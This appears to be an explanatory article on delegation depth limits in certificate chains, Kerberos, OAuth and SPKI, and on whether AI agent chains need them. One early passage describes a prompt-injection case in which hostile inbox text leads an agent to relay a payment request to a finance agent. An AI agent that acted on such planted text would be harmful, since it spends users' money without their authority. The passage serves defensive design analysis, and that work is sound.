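# Delegation depth limits in certificate chains, Kerberos and OAuth token exchange, and whether AI agent chains need them

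## What is a delegation chain, and what does it mean to limit its depth?

In computer security, delegation means that one person or program gives another the authority to act for it. In *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models*, Barka and Sandhu give the example of a professor who lends a colleague a seat on an advising committee. If the colleague passes the seat on to someone else, a delegation chain forms. Since the 1990s, designers of security protocols have had to decide how long such chains may grow. The question now arises again for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to call outside tools and hand parts of a task to other agents.

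### A trip in three hops

Suppose Alice asks a planning agent to prepare a trip. The planning agent delegates the flight to a booking agent, the booking agent delegates the payment to a payment agent, and the payment agent calls a server at Alice's bank.

Alice and the three agents are principals, which are persons, services or programs that can hold authority and answer for its use. For a program, answering for its use means in practice that a log can tie an action to that program and somebody can take its authority away, though it is debatable how far a program can answer for anything. The payment agent shows the bank's server a credential, which is data that proves authority. The server is the verifier, the party that checks credentials before it allows an action.

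Each passing of authority from one principal to the next is a hop, and this chain has three. Delegation depth is the number of hops from the first grantor, so Alice is at depth zero and the payment agent is at depth three. The call to the bank is not a hop, because the bank's server receives a request but no authority to pass on. *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation* (Zhang, Ahn and Chu, 2001) counts depth the same way, by subtracting one from the number of holders along a path. Some specifications count differently, so "a limit of two" may not mean the same thing in each of them.

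The booking agent could also delegate seat selection to one agent and travel insurance to another. Its fan-out, the number of principals to which it delegates directly, would then be three. The chain becomes a tree, which can be shallow and still very large. If every principal delegates to ten others, three hops reach 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 delegates, while an unbranched chain of ten hops reaches ten. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, points out that branches can also merge. A payment agent might receive authority both from the booking agent and directly from the planning agent. It would then have two depths, one for each chain.

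The last basic term is attenuation, which means passing on no more authority than one holds, and usually less. Alice can spend everything in her account. She might let the planning agent spend 1,500 euros on the trip, the planning agent might let the booking agent spend 400 of that on flights, and the payment agent might get permission for one payment of 310 euros to one airline, valid for an hour. Authority can shrink in amount, duration, the things it applies to or the actions it covers.

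A depth limit is a rule that rejects chains longer than a stated number of hops. It does not limit how much authority is passed along the chain. With a limit of two, the bank's server would reject the payment agent, which could have spent only 310 euros with a single airline, but it would accept a planning agent to which Alice had given authority over her whole account. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar failure in a chain of only two hops. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains hostile text that requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction. The payment goes through because the finance agent's credential is valid. Any depth limit that allowed the finance agent to work at all would have allowed this payment.

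Barka and Sandhu list nine characteristics of delegation, with separate entries for how much of a role the delegate receives, how many times the delegate may pass it on, and how many people may receive it at once. They then left chains of more than one step out of their model because they considered multi-step delegation "a very complicated issue".

### Delegation and impersonation

The payment agent could present either of two quite different credentials to the bank. One lists Alice as the customer and the payment agent as the party acting for her. The other lists only Alice. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, call the first arrangement delegation and the second impersonation. Under delegation the agent keeps an identity of its own. Under impersonation the bank cannot tell the agent from Alice, within whatever rights the credential covers. (This narrow sense of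 "delegation" sits awkwardly beside the broad one. A delegation chain in the broad sense can include hops at which one party impersonates another.)

The distinction matters for depth because a verifier cannot count hops that the credential doesn't record. If the payment agent impersonates Alice, its request looks like one from Alice herself, at depth zero, so the bank cannot detect any hops. The issuer would have to enforce the limit earlier, when it issues the credential. Adding only the current actor's name is not enough, because "the payment agent, acting for Alice" could describe a chain of one hop or three. To apply a limit, the bank's server also needs the names of the earlier actors, or a count from a party it trusts.

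### Certificates, tickets and access tokens

A signed certificate ties a public key to a name. In public-key cryptography, each principal signs with a private key, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. The check is of little use to someone who does not know whose public key it is, so a certification authority (CA), an organisation whose key signs certificates for others, signs a statement that a given key belongs to a given subject for a limited period. X.509 is the standard format for such statements. Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, note that a certificate can safely travel over an untrusted network because a verifier can independently check its signature and dates. Verifiers start with the keys of only a few CAs. To accept a certificate from an unfamiliar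 CA, a verifier needs another certificate in which a familiar CA vouches for the unfamiliar one, and sometimes several more in between. This too is a chain of authority, but it passes down the power to vouch for keys and names rather than the power to spend Alice's money.

A Kerberos ticket relies on shared secrets instead. Kerberos is a login protocol from MIT's Project Athena, and *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman, Yu et al., 2005) defines its current version. Every user and every server shares a secret key with a central server, the Key Distribution Center (KDC), which issues all the tickets. If Alice's bank ran Kerberos, her program would ask the KDC for a ticket to the bank's server. The ticket contains her identity, a timestamp and a temporary session key. The KDC encrypts it with the key of the bank's server, so her program can carry the ticket but cannot read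 or alter it. Her program sends the ticket with a fresh message encrypted with the session key, to show that it is not replaying something it intercepted. The bank's server decrypts the ticket with its own key and checks both the ticket and the message.

A Kerberos ticket proves who someone is. Neuman and colleagues warn servers not to treat it as permission to do anything, because authorization is a separate step. One party therefore passes another the ability to appear as Alice, and the bank decides what Alice may do. This is close to impersonation, except that the KDC marks the tickets it issues this way, so a server can treat them with more suspicion than a ticket from Alice herself.

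OAuth 2.0 is the protocol behind the screen where a user lets one application access their account with another. An authorization server issues a credential called an access token, which is checked by the service that holds the data or performs the action. Jones and colleagues describe an access token as standing for "a delegated authorization decision", meaning it is evidence that somebody with the right to do so has agreed to a certain kind of access. The program that carries the token need not be able to read it. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Jones and colleagues suggest narrow permissions and short lifetimes as protection against abuse, and the token in their main worked example expires after one minute.

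### Extending a chain with and without a central server

How designers limit a chain depends mostly on whether the holder of a credential can extend the chain alone. Some certificate holders can add a hop by themselves, while users of Kerberos and of standard OAuth token exchange have to go back to a central server each time.

An ordinary user's certificate does not let its holder sign certificates for others. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke, Welch and colleagues, 2004) defined the proxy certificate, which makes this possible. On the trip, the booking agent would generate a new key pair and send the public key to the planning agent with a request. The planning agent would check the request, sign a proxy certificate with its own private key and send it back. The booking agent could then sign one for the payment agent in the same way. The two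 agents at each hop have to communicate, but no CA takes part, and in this sense the chain grows offline.

Tuecke and colleagues wanted this for scientific computing grids, where programs start other programs all the time and getting a certificate from a CA for each would be a burden. In their main example, an engineer named Steve submits a batch of file transfers from his laptop and then disconnects. Steve unlocks his smartcard once to give a program on the laptop a proxy credential. The program delegates to a transfer service, which delegates to the storage hosts so that they can authenticate to each other. That makes three hops, as on Alice's trip, and Steve may be away for the last of them. Tuecke and colleagues use attenuation to limit the damage if an attacker takes over the machine that runs the transfer service. If Steve's proxy certificate covers only reading the source files and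 writing the destination files, the attacker can read the source files and write rubbish to the destination files, but cannot start jobs in Steve's name or touch his other files.

In Kerberos and OAuth token exchange, each delegation goes through a server. Microsoft's *Kerberos Constrained Delegation Overview* describes a variant in which a service that has received a user's ticket presents it to the KDC and requests a ticket to a second service. In OAuth token exchange, the service sends the token it received to the authorization server and names the next destination. The authorization server validates the token, applies its policy for that destination and, if the policy allows the request, issues a new token. For Alice's trip, the booking agent and the payment agent would each have to make such a request.

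A central server can enforce a depth limit by refusing a hop before it happens, and it can keep the limit in its own configuration, where an administrator can change it quickly. With proxy certificates, nobody can stop the booking agent from signing one more certificate. Any limit has to travel inside the chain, and the bank's server at the far end has to enforce it by rejecting a chain that is too long. The central server, though, has to be reachable at every hop, and all the parties have to accept its authority.

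Neither design detects an agent that copies its bearer token to another agent, because copying creates no new credential and therefore no hop to count.

### Four kinds of control

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways to handle a chain's depth: no control, a yes/no choice on further delegation, and a numeric limit. Working systems add a fourth, the allow-list.

If nothing restricts delegation, anyone who holds authority may pass it on, and so may each holder after them. For example, a CA certificate doesn't limit the length of the chain beneath it unless the issuer fills in an optional field.

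A yes/no flag lets the grantor decide whether the recipient may delegate further. If Alice gives the planning agent a credential with the flag off, that agent can't delegate to the booking agent. If the flag is on, she can't limit how many hops follow, and the chain can continue until someone further down turns the flag off. Kerberos tickets carry such flags, and the KDC checks them when a client requests a new ticket based on an old one.

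A numeric limit gives finer control. With a limit of two, the booking agent receives authority but cannot delegate it further, so Alice would have to raise the limit to three for the trip to go ahead. Zhang and colleagues object that a numeric limit doesn't restrict how many people each holder can delegate to, so authority can still spread to many people within the permitted depth. They suggest combining a maximum depth in the organisation's general policy with a flag on each delegation. Other designers have disagreed sharply over whether a numeric limit is worth having at all.

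An allow-list states which parties may delegate to which, or act for whom, regardless of the chain's length. Microsoft's constrained delegation works this way. In its older form, a domain administrator listed the back-end services that a front-end service could access on a user's behalf, and the people who ran those back-end services had no useful way to find out which front-end services had access. Since Windows Server 2012, the back-end service's administrator can instead list the front-end services to allow. Alice's bank could likewise list one payment agent as the only program that may act for its customers. The rule would be the same whether Alice's authority reached that agent in one hop or five.

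A designer can use several of these at once. Surapani and colleagues describe an "authorization envelope" for an agent's task, a single record that would state the permitted operations, the objects they may affect, the recipients, the time window and the delegation depth.

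## How does a certificate limit the certificates below it?

An X.509 certificate can restrict the chain beneath it with a yes/no flag and a number. Neither existed when engineers first designed a certificate system for the whole Internet, so they built the restrictions into the system's structure.

### The hierarchy of Privacy Enhanced Mail

Privacy Enhanced Mail (PEM) was a set of standards for signing and encrypting e-mail. *Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail* (Kent, 1993) put one organisation, the Internet Policy Registration Authority (IPRA), at the top of the certificate hierarchy. The IPRA could certify only Policy Certification Authorities (PCAs), each of which had to publish its rules for checking identities, sign a legal agreement with the IPRA and pay it a fee. PCAs could certify only certification authorities (CAs), which could certify users or further CAs, such as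 one for each department of a company.

Kent needed this structure because a version 1 certificate had only seven fields: version number, serial number, signature algorithm, issuer's name, validity dates, subject's name and subject's public key. None of these fields distinguishes a CA from an ordinary user or limits how many CAs may follow. Cooper and colleagues explain that software checking a PEM chain needed built-in knowledge of the individual PCAs to decide whether to accept it.

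The top two levels were fixed, but Kent set no limit on the number of levels below them, so a path could run from a PCA down through "zero or more CAs". Instead, each CA was limited by name. Names in the X.500 directory form a tree that runs from country to organisation to department to person, and a CA could sign only for names beneath its own. A university's CA could certify the physics department, and the department could certify its staff, but neither could certify a bank. Each hop passed on a smaller part of the tree, which provided attenuation without a hop count. In principle, the rule also limited users who signed certificates without permission, since they could vouch only for names beneath their own entries.

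The PEM hierarchy was rigid. Every path started at the IPRA, and two companies could vouch for each other directly only for applications other than PEM. The standards bodies concluded from attempts to deploy PEM that certificates needed more fields, and in June 1996 they completed the basic format of version 3, which has room for extensions. A CA could now put restrictions into the certificates it signed, so verifiers no longer needed a single root for the whole Internet. A company's software could start its chains from the company's own CA.

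### The basicConstraints extension

The basicConstraints extension limits chains and has two fields. The cA field is true or false and controls whether the subject's key may sign other certificates. The pathLenConstraint field, or path length, is an optional whole number that limits how many CAs may follow.

The two fields have opposite defaults. If a version 3 certificate lacks the basic constraints extension, or the cA field is false, verifiers must not accept the subject's signature on any other certificate. If the path length is missing, there is no limit, so a CA that forgets to set it creates a certificate that can extend the chain indefinitely.

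Cooper and colleagues define a CA certificate's path length as the maximum number of intermediate certificates that may follow it in a valid path. This count excludes the last certificate in the path and self-issued certificates, which a CA issues to itself. A CA with a path length of 0 can therefore certify websites and users, but not other CAs. If a hop means passing on the power to sign certificates, a path length of 0 allows no hops and 1 allows one. Counting signatures instead gives a figure one higher, because the last certificate is also signed.

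*Path Length constraint limitations and bypasses* (2025), a write-up of tests on the feature, describes a typical arrangement. The root CA has no limit and certifies a policy CA with a path length of 1. The policy CA then certifies an issuing CA with a path length of 0, which issues the everyday certificates for websites and users. A larger organisation might give its policy CA a path length of 3 to leave room for more levels.

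Every CA that signs certificates must have the extension in its own certificate, and the extension must be marked critical. Software that cannot process a critical extension must reject the certificate. This rule is meant to keep older programs from ignoring restrictions they do not support.

### How a verifier checks the length

Cooper and colleagues describe how to check a path of *n* certificates. The path starts with the certificate just below the trust anchor, which is a CA whose name and key the verifier already trusts, and ends with the certificate the verifier wants to use. The software sets a counter called max_path_length, or *M*, to *n* at the start.

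For each certificate, the software checks the signature, the dates, the issuer's name and whether the issuer has revoked it. For every certificate except the last, Cooper and colleagues then require these steps, among others:

1. Check that the cA field is true.
2. Unless the certificate is self-issued, check that *M* is greater than zero and subtract one.
3. If the certificate has a path length smaller than *M*, lower *M* to that number.
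4. If the certificate lists the permitted uses of its key, check that signing certificates is one of them.

For a certificate that is not self-issued and has path length *p*, steps 2 and 3 together replace *M* with min(*M* − 1, *p*), provided that *M* was above zero. If it has no path length, they reduce *M* by one.

The starting value of *M* is high enough that *M* cannot run out unless a certificate sets a lower limit, because a path of *n* certificates has at most *n* − 1 intermediates. The software subtracts before it reads each certificate's path length, so a CA's limit applies to the certificates below it and not to the CA itself.

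Step 3 can only lower the counter. Suppose a CA with a path length of 1 certifies another CA and writes a path length of 10 into the new certificate. The verifier reaches the new certificate with *M* at 1, subtracts one and ignores the 10. A CA can pass on less depth than it has but never more, which is attenuation applied to depth. Proxy certificates have their own counter, and designers have proposed similar ones for AI agents' tokens.

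Pigweed, Google's collection of software for small devices, includes certificate chains for testing path lengths. In two of them, the first CA below the root has a path length of 1, and the chains differ by one certificate. With the root as the trust anchor, the procedure runs as follows.

| Certificate | Chain of three | Chain of four |
|---|---|---|
| Start | *M* = 3 | *M* = 4 |
| First CA, path length 1 | *M* falls to 2, then to 1 | *M* falls to 3, then to 1 |
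| Second CA, no path length | *M* falls to 0 | *M* falls to 0 |
| Third certificate | Last in the path, so no length check: accepted | A third CA, but *M* is already 0: rejected |
| Fourth certificate | None | Not reached |

The verifier rejects the longer chain at the third CA, before it looks at the website's certificate.

As with proxy certificates, only the verifier enforces the limit, and a CA can still sign a certificate that breaks it. Peter Magnusson encountered this in October 2018 while testing OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. An intermediate CA with a path length of 0 had signed a certificate with the cA field set to true, and OpenSSL accepted it. Dukhovni (2018), in *openssl verify accepting CA certs issued by intermediate with CA:TRUE, pathlen:0*, replied that this was correct because the certificate was the last in its path, where the cA field has no effect, and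 that the verifier should reject the path only when that certificate is used to sign another one.

### Why self-issued certificates do not count

A certificate is self-issued if the issuer and the subject have the same name. When a CA replaces its keys, it uses such certificates to sign its new public key with its old private key and its old public key with its new private key. Verifiers that have only one of the two public keys can then check that the other belongs to the same CA.

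If these certificates counted, replacing a key could break working chains. For example, an issuing CA with a path length of 0 might sign its new key with its old one. Chains to newly certified websites would then contain two certificates for this CA, one for each key. The certificate for the old key would lower *M* to 0, and the one for the new key would fail the check, even though no additional organisation had gained any power. In delegation terms, the same principal holds both keys, so there has been no hop. According to Pigweed's test notes, the exemption also applies when one hierarchy absorbs the root of another, which leaves a self-signed certificate in the middle of older chains.

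The exemption applies only if the names match exactly. In September 2022 an OpenSSL user, Andrew, described a change of root key that failed because they didn't. The old root, which had a path length of 1, had signed a link certificate for the new root. The new root had certified a subordinate CA, which had certified the final user. Both roots were called "Root CA", but their full names also contained a number, 1 for the old root and 2 for the new, so the link certificate was not self-issued. OpenSSL 1.1.1 therefore counted two intermediates, the link certificate and the subordinate CA, and rejected the chain for exceeding the limit of 1.

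Without the link certificate, OpenSSL accepted the user's certificate because it could start the chain from the new root, which it also trusted. The certificate's depth depended on which root the chain started from, and only one of the two depths was within the limit. OpenSSL 1.0.2 had accepted the certificate even with the link certificate present.

### Can a CA copy itself?

The exemption lets an intermediate CA "clone" itself without asking the CA above it, an obvious weakness that briansmith described for Mozilla's certificate library in *mozilla::pkix counts self-issued certificates in its enforcement of path length constraints*. For example, a higher CA that wants every CA beneath it to use a key of at least 2,048 bits can refuse to certify a shorter one, but it cannot stop an approved CA from certifying a shorter key for itself.

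Magnusson was more critical in the OpenSSL discussion, calling path length "useless for limiting impact of a temporary CA breach". An intruder who gains control of an issuing CA with a path length of 0 can generate a new key pair and have the CA sign just one certificate for the new public key under the CA's own name. The intruder then still has a working CA key after the CA discovers the break-in and removes their access.

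An intruder who has stolen the CA's private key gains little from a copy, because the stolen key can sign the same certificates. The copy matters when the CA keeps its key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the CA's software can make the module sign things but cannot take the key. *Path Length constraint limitations and bypasses* calls this key misuse and points out that a self-issued certificate turns it into a lasting compromise.

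Cooper and colleagues offer a partial answer. They describe self-issued certificates as a way to move from one "non-compromised" key pair to the next, and they require every certificate issued to a CA to be revoked if an attacker has obtained the CA's key. Revocation would also disable the copy, because every chain through the copy passes through the CA's original certificate. The copy gains no depth either, since *M* stays at 0, and the intruder therefore cannot set up a CA under another name. But revocation helps only if somebody notices the break-in, and a copy lets the intruder do most of the work elsewhere, where the CA's staff cannot see it.

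For that reason, the remedies in *Path Length constraint limitations and bypasses* concern detection. A CA can compare the security module's log with its own list of issued certificates and look for signatures that match nothing on the list. Verifiers can refuse CA certificates that do not appear in public Certificate Transparency logs. Servers that report whether a certificate has been revoked are less dependable for detection, because the intruder can reuse the serial number of a legitimate certificate or direct verifiers to a server the intruder controls.

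Mozilla's developers instead ignored the exemption, so their library counted every intermediate, including self-issued ones, contrary to the standard. briansmith had filed this as a bug, but closed the report about two years later because experience had shown that no servers needed the exemption and supporting it would only complicate the code. Go's standard library and the Rust library webpki count the same way. A chain with a renewed key can therefore pass in OpenSSL but fail in Firefox.

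Mozilla's choice seems better for the web, because it closes a real security hole and, on Mozilla's evidence, breaks nothing that anyone uses. The stricter count is riskier for private certificate systems that renew keys with link certificates, as Andrew's did. It also offers limited protection against intruders, because someone who could use a CA's key for an afternoon could sign long-lived certificates for hundreds of websites under any path length limit.

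### Errors in certificate software

The worst known failure was in Internet Explorer, which did not check basicConstraints at all. Mike Benham, later better known as Moxie Marlinspike, reported it in August 2002. Anyone with an ordinary certificate for their own website could use the certificate's key to sign a certificate for a bank, and the browser would accept the result. The fault was in Windows code that other programs also used, and Microsoft published a fix that September in its security bulletin MS02-050. Konqueror, a browser for Linux, had the same fault. Apple had to fix it in the iPhone's software as late as July 2011.

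A path length of 0 on the issuing CA's certificate should also have blocked this attack, because the attacker's website certificate would have exceeded the limit on intermediates, whatever its cA field contained. But the cA field and the path length are in the same extension, so software that skipped the extension checked neither.

Later errors were subtler, and several came from the exemption for self-issued certificates. Magnusson ran tests in 2018 because, according to *Path Length constraint limitations and bypasses*, a customer wanted to know whether path lengths could stop an intruder with brief access to a CA from setting up a permanent one. One test chain ran from a root through an intermediate with a path length of 0 to a rogue CA named EvilServer, and then to a server certificate that Magnusson had accidentally given the same name. OpenSSL accepted the chain, which it should have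 rejected. Dukhovni found that OpenSSL had treated the server certificate as self-issued because its issuer and subject had the same name, although only CA certificates can be self-issued. This threw the count off by one.

Magnusson's *Path Length Constraint ignored for Root and any self-issued certificate* (2018) reported another error a few days later. A self-issued certificate does not count toward the limit set above it, but it can still set a limit for the certificates below it. OpenSSL's code mixed up these two rules and ignored any path length set in a self-issued certificate, including the root's own.

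This was not obviously wrong for the root. Abalea pointed out in the same discussion that the path excludes the trust anchor, so the standard procedure never reads a limit in the root certificate. Another participant had assumed that a path length of 0 on a root meant infinity. Dukhovni agreed that a trust anchor is strictly only a name and a key, but thought it reasonable to apply the root's limit anyway, and committed both repairs on 18 October 2018. Cooper and colleagues let software use or ignore restrictions in a self-signed root certificate, so an organisation that depends on a limit should put it in the first certificate below the root.

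BoringSSL, Google's fork of OpenSSL, more recently fixed a related error in its certificate code, *crypto/x509*. In the test chain for the fix, a CA with a path length of 1 issues itself a renewed certificate with a new key and a path length of 0. It then uses the new key to certify another CA, which certifies a server. The renewed certificate lowers *M* to 0, so the verifier should reject the CA below it, but BoringSSL ignored the new limit and accepted that CA under the old limit of 1. The error mattered only if a CA lowered its limit when it renewed its key, which may explain why the error lasted so long.

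Errors can also lock out legitimate users. On 2 April 2020 a programmer called m-j-jam reported that Go's *crypto/x509* library let people set a path length on certificates that were not CA certificates. The standard forbids this, although the path length has no effect in such a certificate. Many of these certificates were in use, and when OpenSSL 1.1.1f began to reject them, connections to the servers that relied on them failed. Go's maintainers scheduled a fix for version 1.15. Their first attempt also rejected −1, the library's own value for "no path length", and they corrected it on 26 May.

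Implementers repeatedly got this rule wrong, even though it is one line of arithmetic. This is partly because Cooper and colleagues require implementations to produce the same results as their procedure but not to follow the same steps. OpenSSL, for instance, counts up from the website's certificate instead of down from the root, so its programmers had to work out where each exception belonged. *Path Length constraint limitations and bypasses* suggests that the mistakes also happened because hardly anyone tests path lengths. The OpenSSL errors had probably been there for years before Magnusson found them with little effort.

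### Counters that remove a privilege

Version 3 certificates can contain three more numbers that count certificates, all of which concern certificate policies. A certificate policy is an identifier for the rules that a CA followed when it issued a certificate, such as how carefully it had to check the subject's identity. One CA can declare another organisation's policy equivalent to its own, which is called policy mapping. A wildcard, anyPolicy, matches every policy.

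The policyConstraints extension can contain two of the numbers. Cooper and colleagues define inhibitPolicyMapping as the number of further certificates that may appear in the path before policy mapping is forbidden. If a company certifies a partner's CA with a value of 1, the partner can declare policies equivalent in the certificates it issues, but the CAs below the partner cannot. The other number, requireExplicitPolicy, sets how many more certificates may appear before every certificate in the path must carry an acceptable policy. The separate inhibitAnyPolicy extension sets how many more certificates may appear before verifiers ignore the wildcard policy.

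Verifiers handle these numbers much as they handle *M*. Each number falls by one for every certificate that is not self-issued, and a later certificate can lower it but not raise it. When *M* reaches zero, no further CA can join the chain, but when inhibitPolicyMapping reaches zero, the chain can continue and the CAs further down only lose a privilege. A designer who worries about distant delegates could therefore reduce their authority with each hop instead of excluding them after a fixed number of hops.

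### What the limit prevents on the web

The cA flag keeps a CA's customers from becoming CAs themselves. In 2002, Internet Explorer did not check the flag, so any website owner with a certificate could issue a valid certificate for any other website. The path length limits the smaller group of customers that have a legitimate CA certificate and might use it to create more CAs that the original issuer has never examined.

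Browser makers and CAs agree on the rules for public web certificates in the CA/Browser Forum, which rewrote its Baseline Requirements in 2023. These rules require every CA certificate to have the cA field set to true. The path length is an optional extra precaution for CAs below the root, and the Forum recommends leaving it out of root certificates.

A path length also leaves a CA free to certify any name. In May 2016, people on a cryptography mailing list were discussing a CA certificate issued to Blue Coat, a company that sold equipment for inspecting encrypted traffic. They worried that such a certificate would let its holder impersonate websites and read the traffic. When somebody asked what a path length of 0 would mean, Dukhovni (2016), in *Blue Coat has been issued a MITM encryption certificate*, answered that the holder could certify websites and users but could not create further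 intermediate CAs. The holder could still impersonate a bank's website, because that takes only one forged certificate and no CA below the holder's own.

A separate extension, nameConstraints, addresses that risk. It brings back PEM's naming rule as an option, so an issuer can restrict a company's CA to certifying names under example.com.

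## Why did some designers choose a number and others a yes/no flag?

The designers of X.509 version 3 gave CAs both a flag and an optional number. Soon afterwards, the engineers working on SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) for the Internet Engineering Task Force started with a number, argued about it, replaced it with a flag and wrote down their reasons.

*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) argues that certificates should prove what a keyholder is allowed to do rather than the keyholder's identity. A program that guards a file must check whether the keyholder may open it, but rarely needs the keyholder's name. An SPKI certificate therefore attaches a permission directly to a public key. If the issuer allows it, the keyholder can pass on all or part of that permission by signing another certificate, without involving the file's owner or a certificate authority.

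The SPKI designers' main example is a firewall in front of a network of US military computers. A list of everyone allowed through would be enormous, and it would need further rules about who in the Army may admit people from the Navy. With SPKI, the firewall's list has one entry, the Secretary of Defense's key. The Secretary signs certificates for subordinates, who sign certificates for theirs, until someone in the enlisted ranks may use one protocol but not pass that permission on. The firewall's operators don't need to know how many ranks lie in between.

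### The three camps

Some members of the group wanted no control over further delegation because they thought a ban could not work. Suppose the booking agent may spend Alice's money but may not delegate. It can still give the payment agent a copy of its private key, or keep the key and run a small service that signs whatever the payment agent sends. The bank's server receives a valid signature in both cases. Ellison and colleagues add that a ban might encourage bad security habits. Lending a key, for example, gives the borrower all of the lender's permissions, whereas a certificate can grant just one. *Simple Public Key Certificate* (Ellison, Frantz and Thomas, 1997), an early draft of the SPKI format, let people delegate without a certification authority partly so that they would have less reason to lend their keys.

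A second camp wanted a yes/no flag because some grantors need to forbid delegation. Their example was the US Commerce Department, which then controlled exports of encryption software. The department might have a key that can declare software exportable, and might delegate that power to manufacturers. It would presumably want a legal agreement with each manufacturer, and each manufacturer's certificate would show that it had signed one. If a manufacturer could delegate further, a company that had signed nothing could clear its own software for export.

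The third camp wanted a number, to control how far a permission could spread. Ellison and colleagues give this case a single sentence.

The group chose the flag, though all three positions kept their supporters. Ellison and colleagues answer those who wanted no control by arguing that people will value their private keys too much to lend them, or that hardware will prevent copying. They concede that neither stops a key holder from running a signing service, and suggest only that a lack of network connections might make this difficult. That argument was weak in 1999 and is weaker now that most computers are always online.

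The yes/no flag is easier to defend as a rule for honest parties. A manufacturer that could lose its contract will probably obey it. If the booking agent lends out its key anyway, the bank's log will show that key, so the booking agent is responsible for the payment.

### Why the number lost

The original design used a number. The "May-delegate" field in the March 1997 draft held an integer, and the draft listed whether to make it a boolean (true or false) as an open issue. The next draft, *Simple Public Key Certificate* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1997), stated a general aim of offering as few options as possible, to keep programs small and simple. But the 1999 account gives two more specific reasons for dropping the number.

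The main reason for choosing a yes/no flag was that nobody could predict the right depth. A keyholder may always need one more level, for instance to create a temporary signing key for a laptop. Suppose Alice allows at most three hops for her trip, and the booking agent's operator then moves the agent to a new machine with its own key. The agent's main key signs a certificate for the new key, which adds a fourth hop, and the bank rejects the payment even though no other party has gained any authority.

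X.509 avoids this problem by not counting self-issued certificates. SPKI verifiers could not identify self-issued certificates by comparing names, because SPKI certificates need not contain names and Ellison and colleagues define a principal as a key. A verifier therefore cannot tell the booking agent's second key from a stranger's. For much the same reason, the group did not try to stop people who may delegate a permission from using it themselves. Anyone barred from using the permission could create another key pair and delegate to that.

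SPKI gave people who replace their keys a way around the flag. A certificate can grant a permission to a local name, such as "whichever key the holder of key *K* calls carl", and the holder of *K* can later attach that name to a new laptop key with a separate naming certificate. This works even if the flag is off, because naming certificates have no delegation field. Ellison and colleagues recommend the method for moving from a well-protected, rarely used key to one for everyday work, and note that it lets the holder of *K* "delegate at will". A grantor who wants to forbid delegation must therefore grant the permission to a key rather than a name. The X.509 exemption that lets a CA clone itself has a similar drawback.

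### Depth and width

The other reason for dropping the number was that it does not limit the width of the delegation tree, a point Zhang and colleagues later repeated. If each principal delegates to *f* others and the limit is *d* hops, the number of delegated credentials can reach *f* + *f*² + … + *f*ᵈ.

| Depth limit | Fan-out of 5 | Fan-out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
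| 3 | 155 | 127,550 |
| 4 | 780 | 6,377,550 |

With a depth limit of three, a fan-out of 5 allows 155 credentials and a fan-out of 50 allows 127,550. A tree with a fan-out of 5 would need eight hops to exceed 127,550. Someone who reads "depth 3" in a certificate therefore learns almost nothing about how many parties might end up with the permission.

This shows that a number is a loose control, as Ellison and colleagues say, but not that a flag is better. A flag that permits delegation limits neither depth nor width. At a fan-out of 50, lowering the limit from three to two removes 98% of the possible credentials, and a flag can't do that while still allowing a second hop. The case against a number depends instead on the difficulty of predicting how many hops will be needed.

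A limit on width, meaning how many certificates each keyholder can issue, would have been hard for the group to enforce. A keyholder can sign fifty certificates offline, and each verifier sees only the chain presented to it, so it can't tell how many others the keyholder has signed. A central server that issues every credential could count them.

### The flag in the reduction rule

An SPKI verifier checks a chain by merging two certificates at a time. It first turns each certificate into five fields: the issuer *I*, the subject *S*, the delegation flag *D*, the authorization *A* and the validity dates *V*. Ellison and colleagues give this rule for merging them:

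⟨*I*₁, *S*₁, *D*₁, *A*₁, *V*₁⟩ + ⟨*I*₂, *S*₂, *D*₂, *A*₂, *V*₂⟩ → ⟨*I*₁, *S*₂, *D*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *V*₁ ∩ *V*₂⟩

The merger is valid only if the subject of the first certificate issued the second (*S*₁ = *I*₂) and had permission to delegate (*D*₁ is TRUE), and the two certificates overlap in both authority and validity dates. The result carries only the authority and dates that both certificates allow.

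The March 1997 draft includes a sample authorization for spending money that sets a maximum amount for each payment. When a verifier merges two such authorizations, it keeps the smaller maximum. For Alice's trip, the bank's server would start from its own list of account holders and work down the chain.

| Certificate | *D* | Maximum per payment | Result after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own entry for Alice | TRUE | None | Alice may spend any amount |
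| Alice to planning agent | TRUE | €1,500 | Planning agent may spend €1,500 and delegate |
| Planning agent to booking agent | FALSE | €400 | Booking agent may spend €400 but not delegate |
| Booking agent to payment agent | FALSE | €310 | Merger fails, because the booking agent's *D* is FALSE |

Alice has no part in setting the booking agent's flag. If the planning agent had set it to TRUE, the last merger would have succeeded and the payment agent could have spent €310.

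A number would have let Alice decide how far the delegation could go. The 1997 draft's alternative rule for integers required the number to fall at every hop (*D*₁ > *D*₂). If Alice gave the planning agent a 1, it could give the booking agent only a 0, and the booking agent could not delegate. She would have to start with a 2 for the trip to go ahead. The best argument for a number is that the first grantor can fix the end of the chain without relying on anyone further down to turn off a flag. The integer rule was also stricter than the one in X.509, because an SPKI verifier would have rejected the whole chain over an excessive number, which an X.509 verifier ignores.

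The draft's boolean version seems to have contained a mistake. It required *D*₁ ≥ *D*₂, which two FALSE values satisfy if FALSE counts as 0 and TRUE as 1. Read literally, the rule would have let the booking agent delegate with its flag off. The 1999 rule prevents this by requiring *D*₁ to be TRUE.

Intersecting authorities doesn't limit width either. The planning agent could sign certificates for ten booking agents at €1,500 each, because the rule doesn't divide the amount among them.

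After merging a chain, a verifier can sign the result as a new certificate to save work next time. The new certificate keeps the flag, and would also keep a number giving the delegations remaining. But it doesn't keep the individual hops, so a verifier that counts hops itself would find only one certificate.

### Why proxy certificates kept the number

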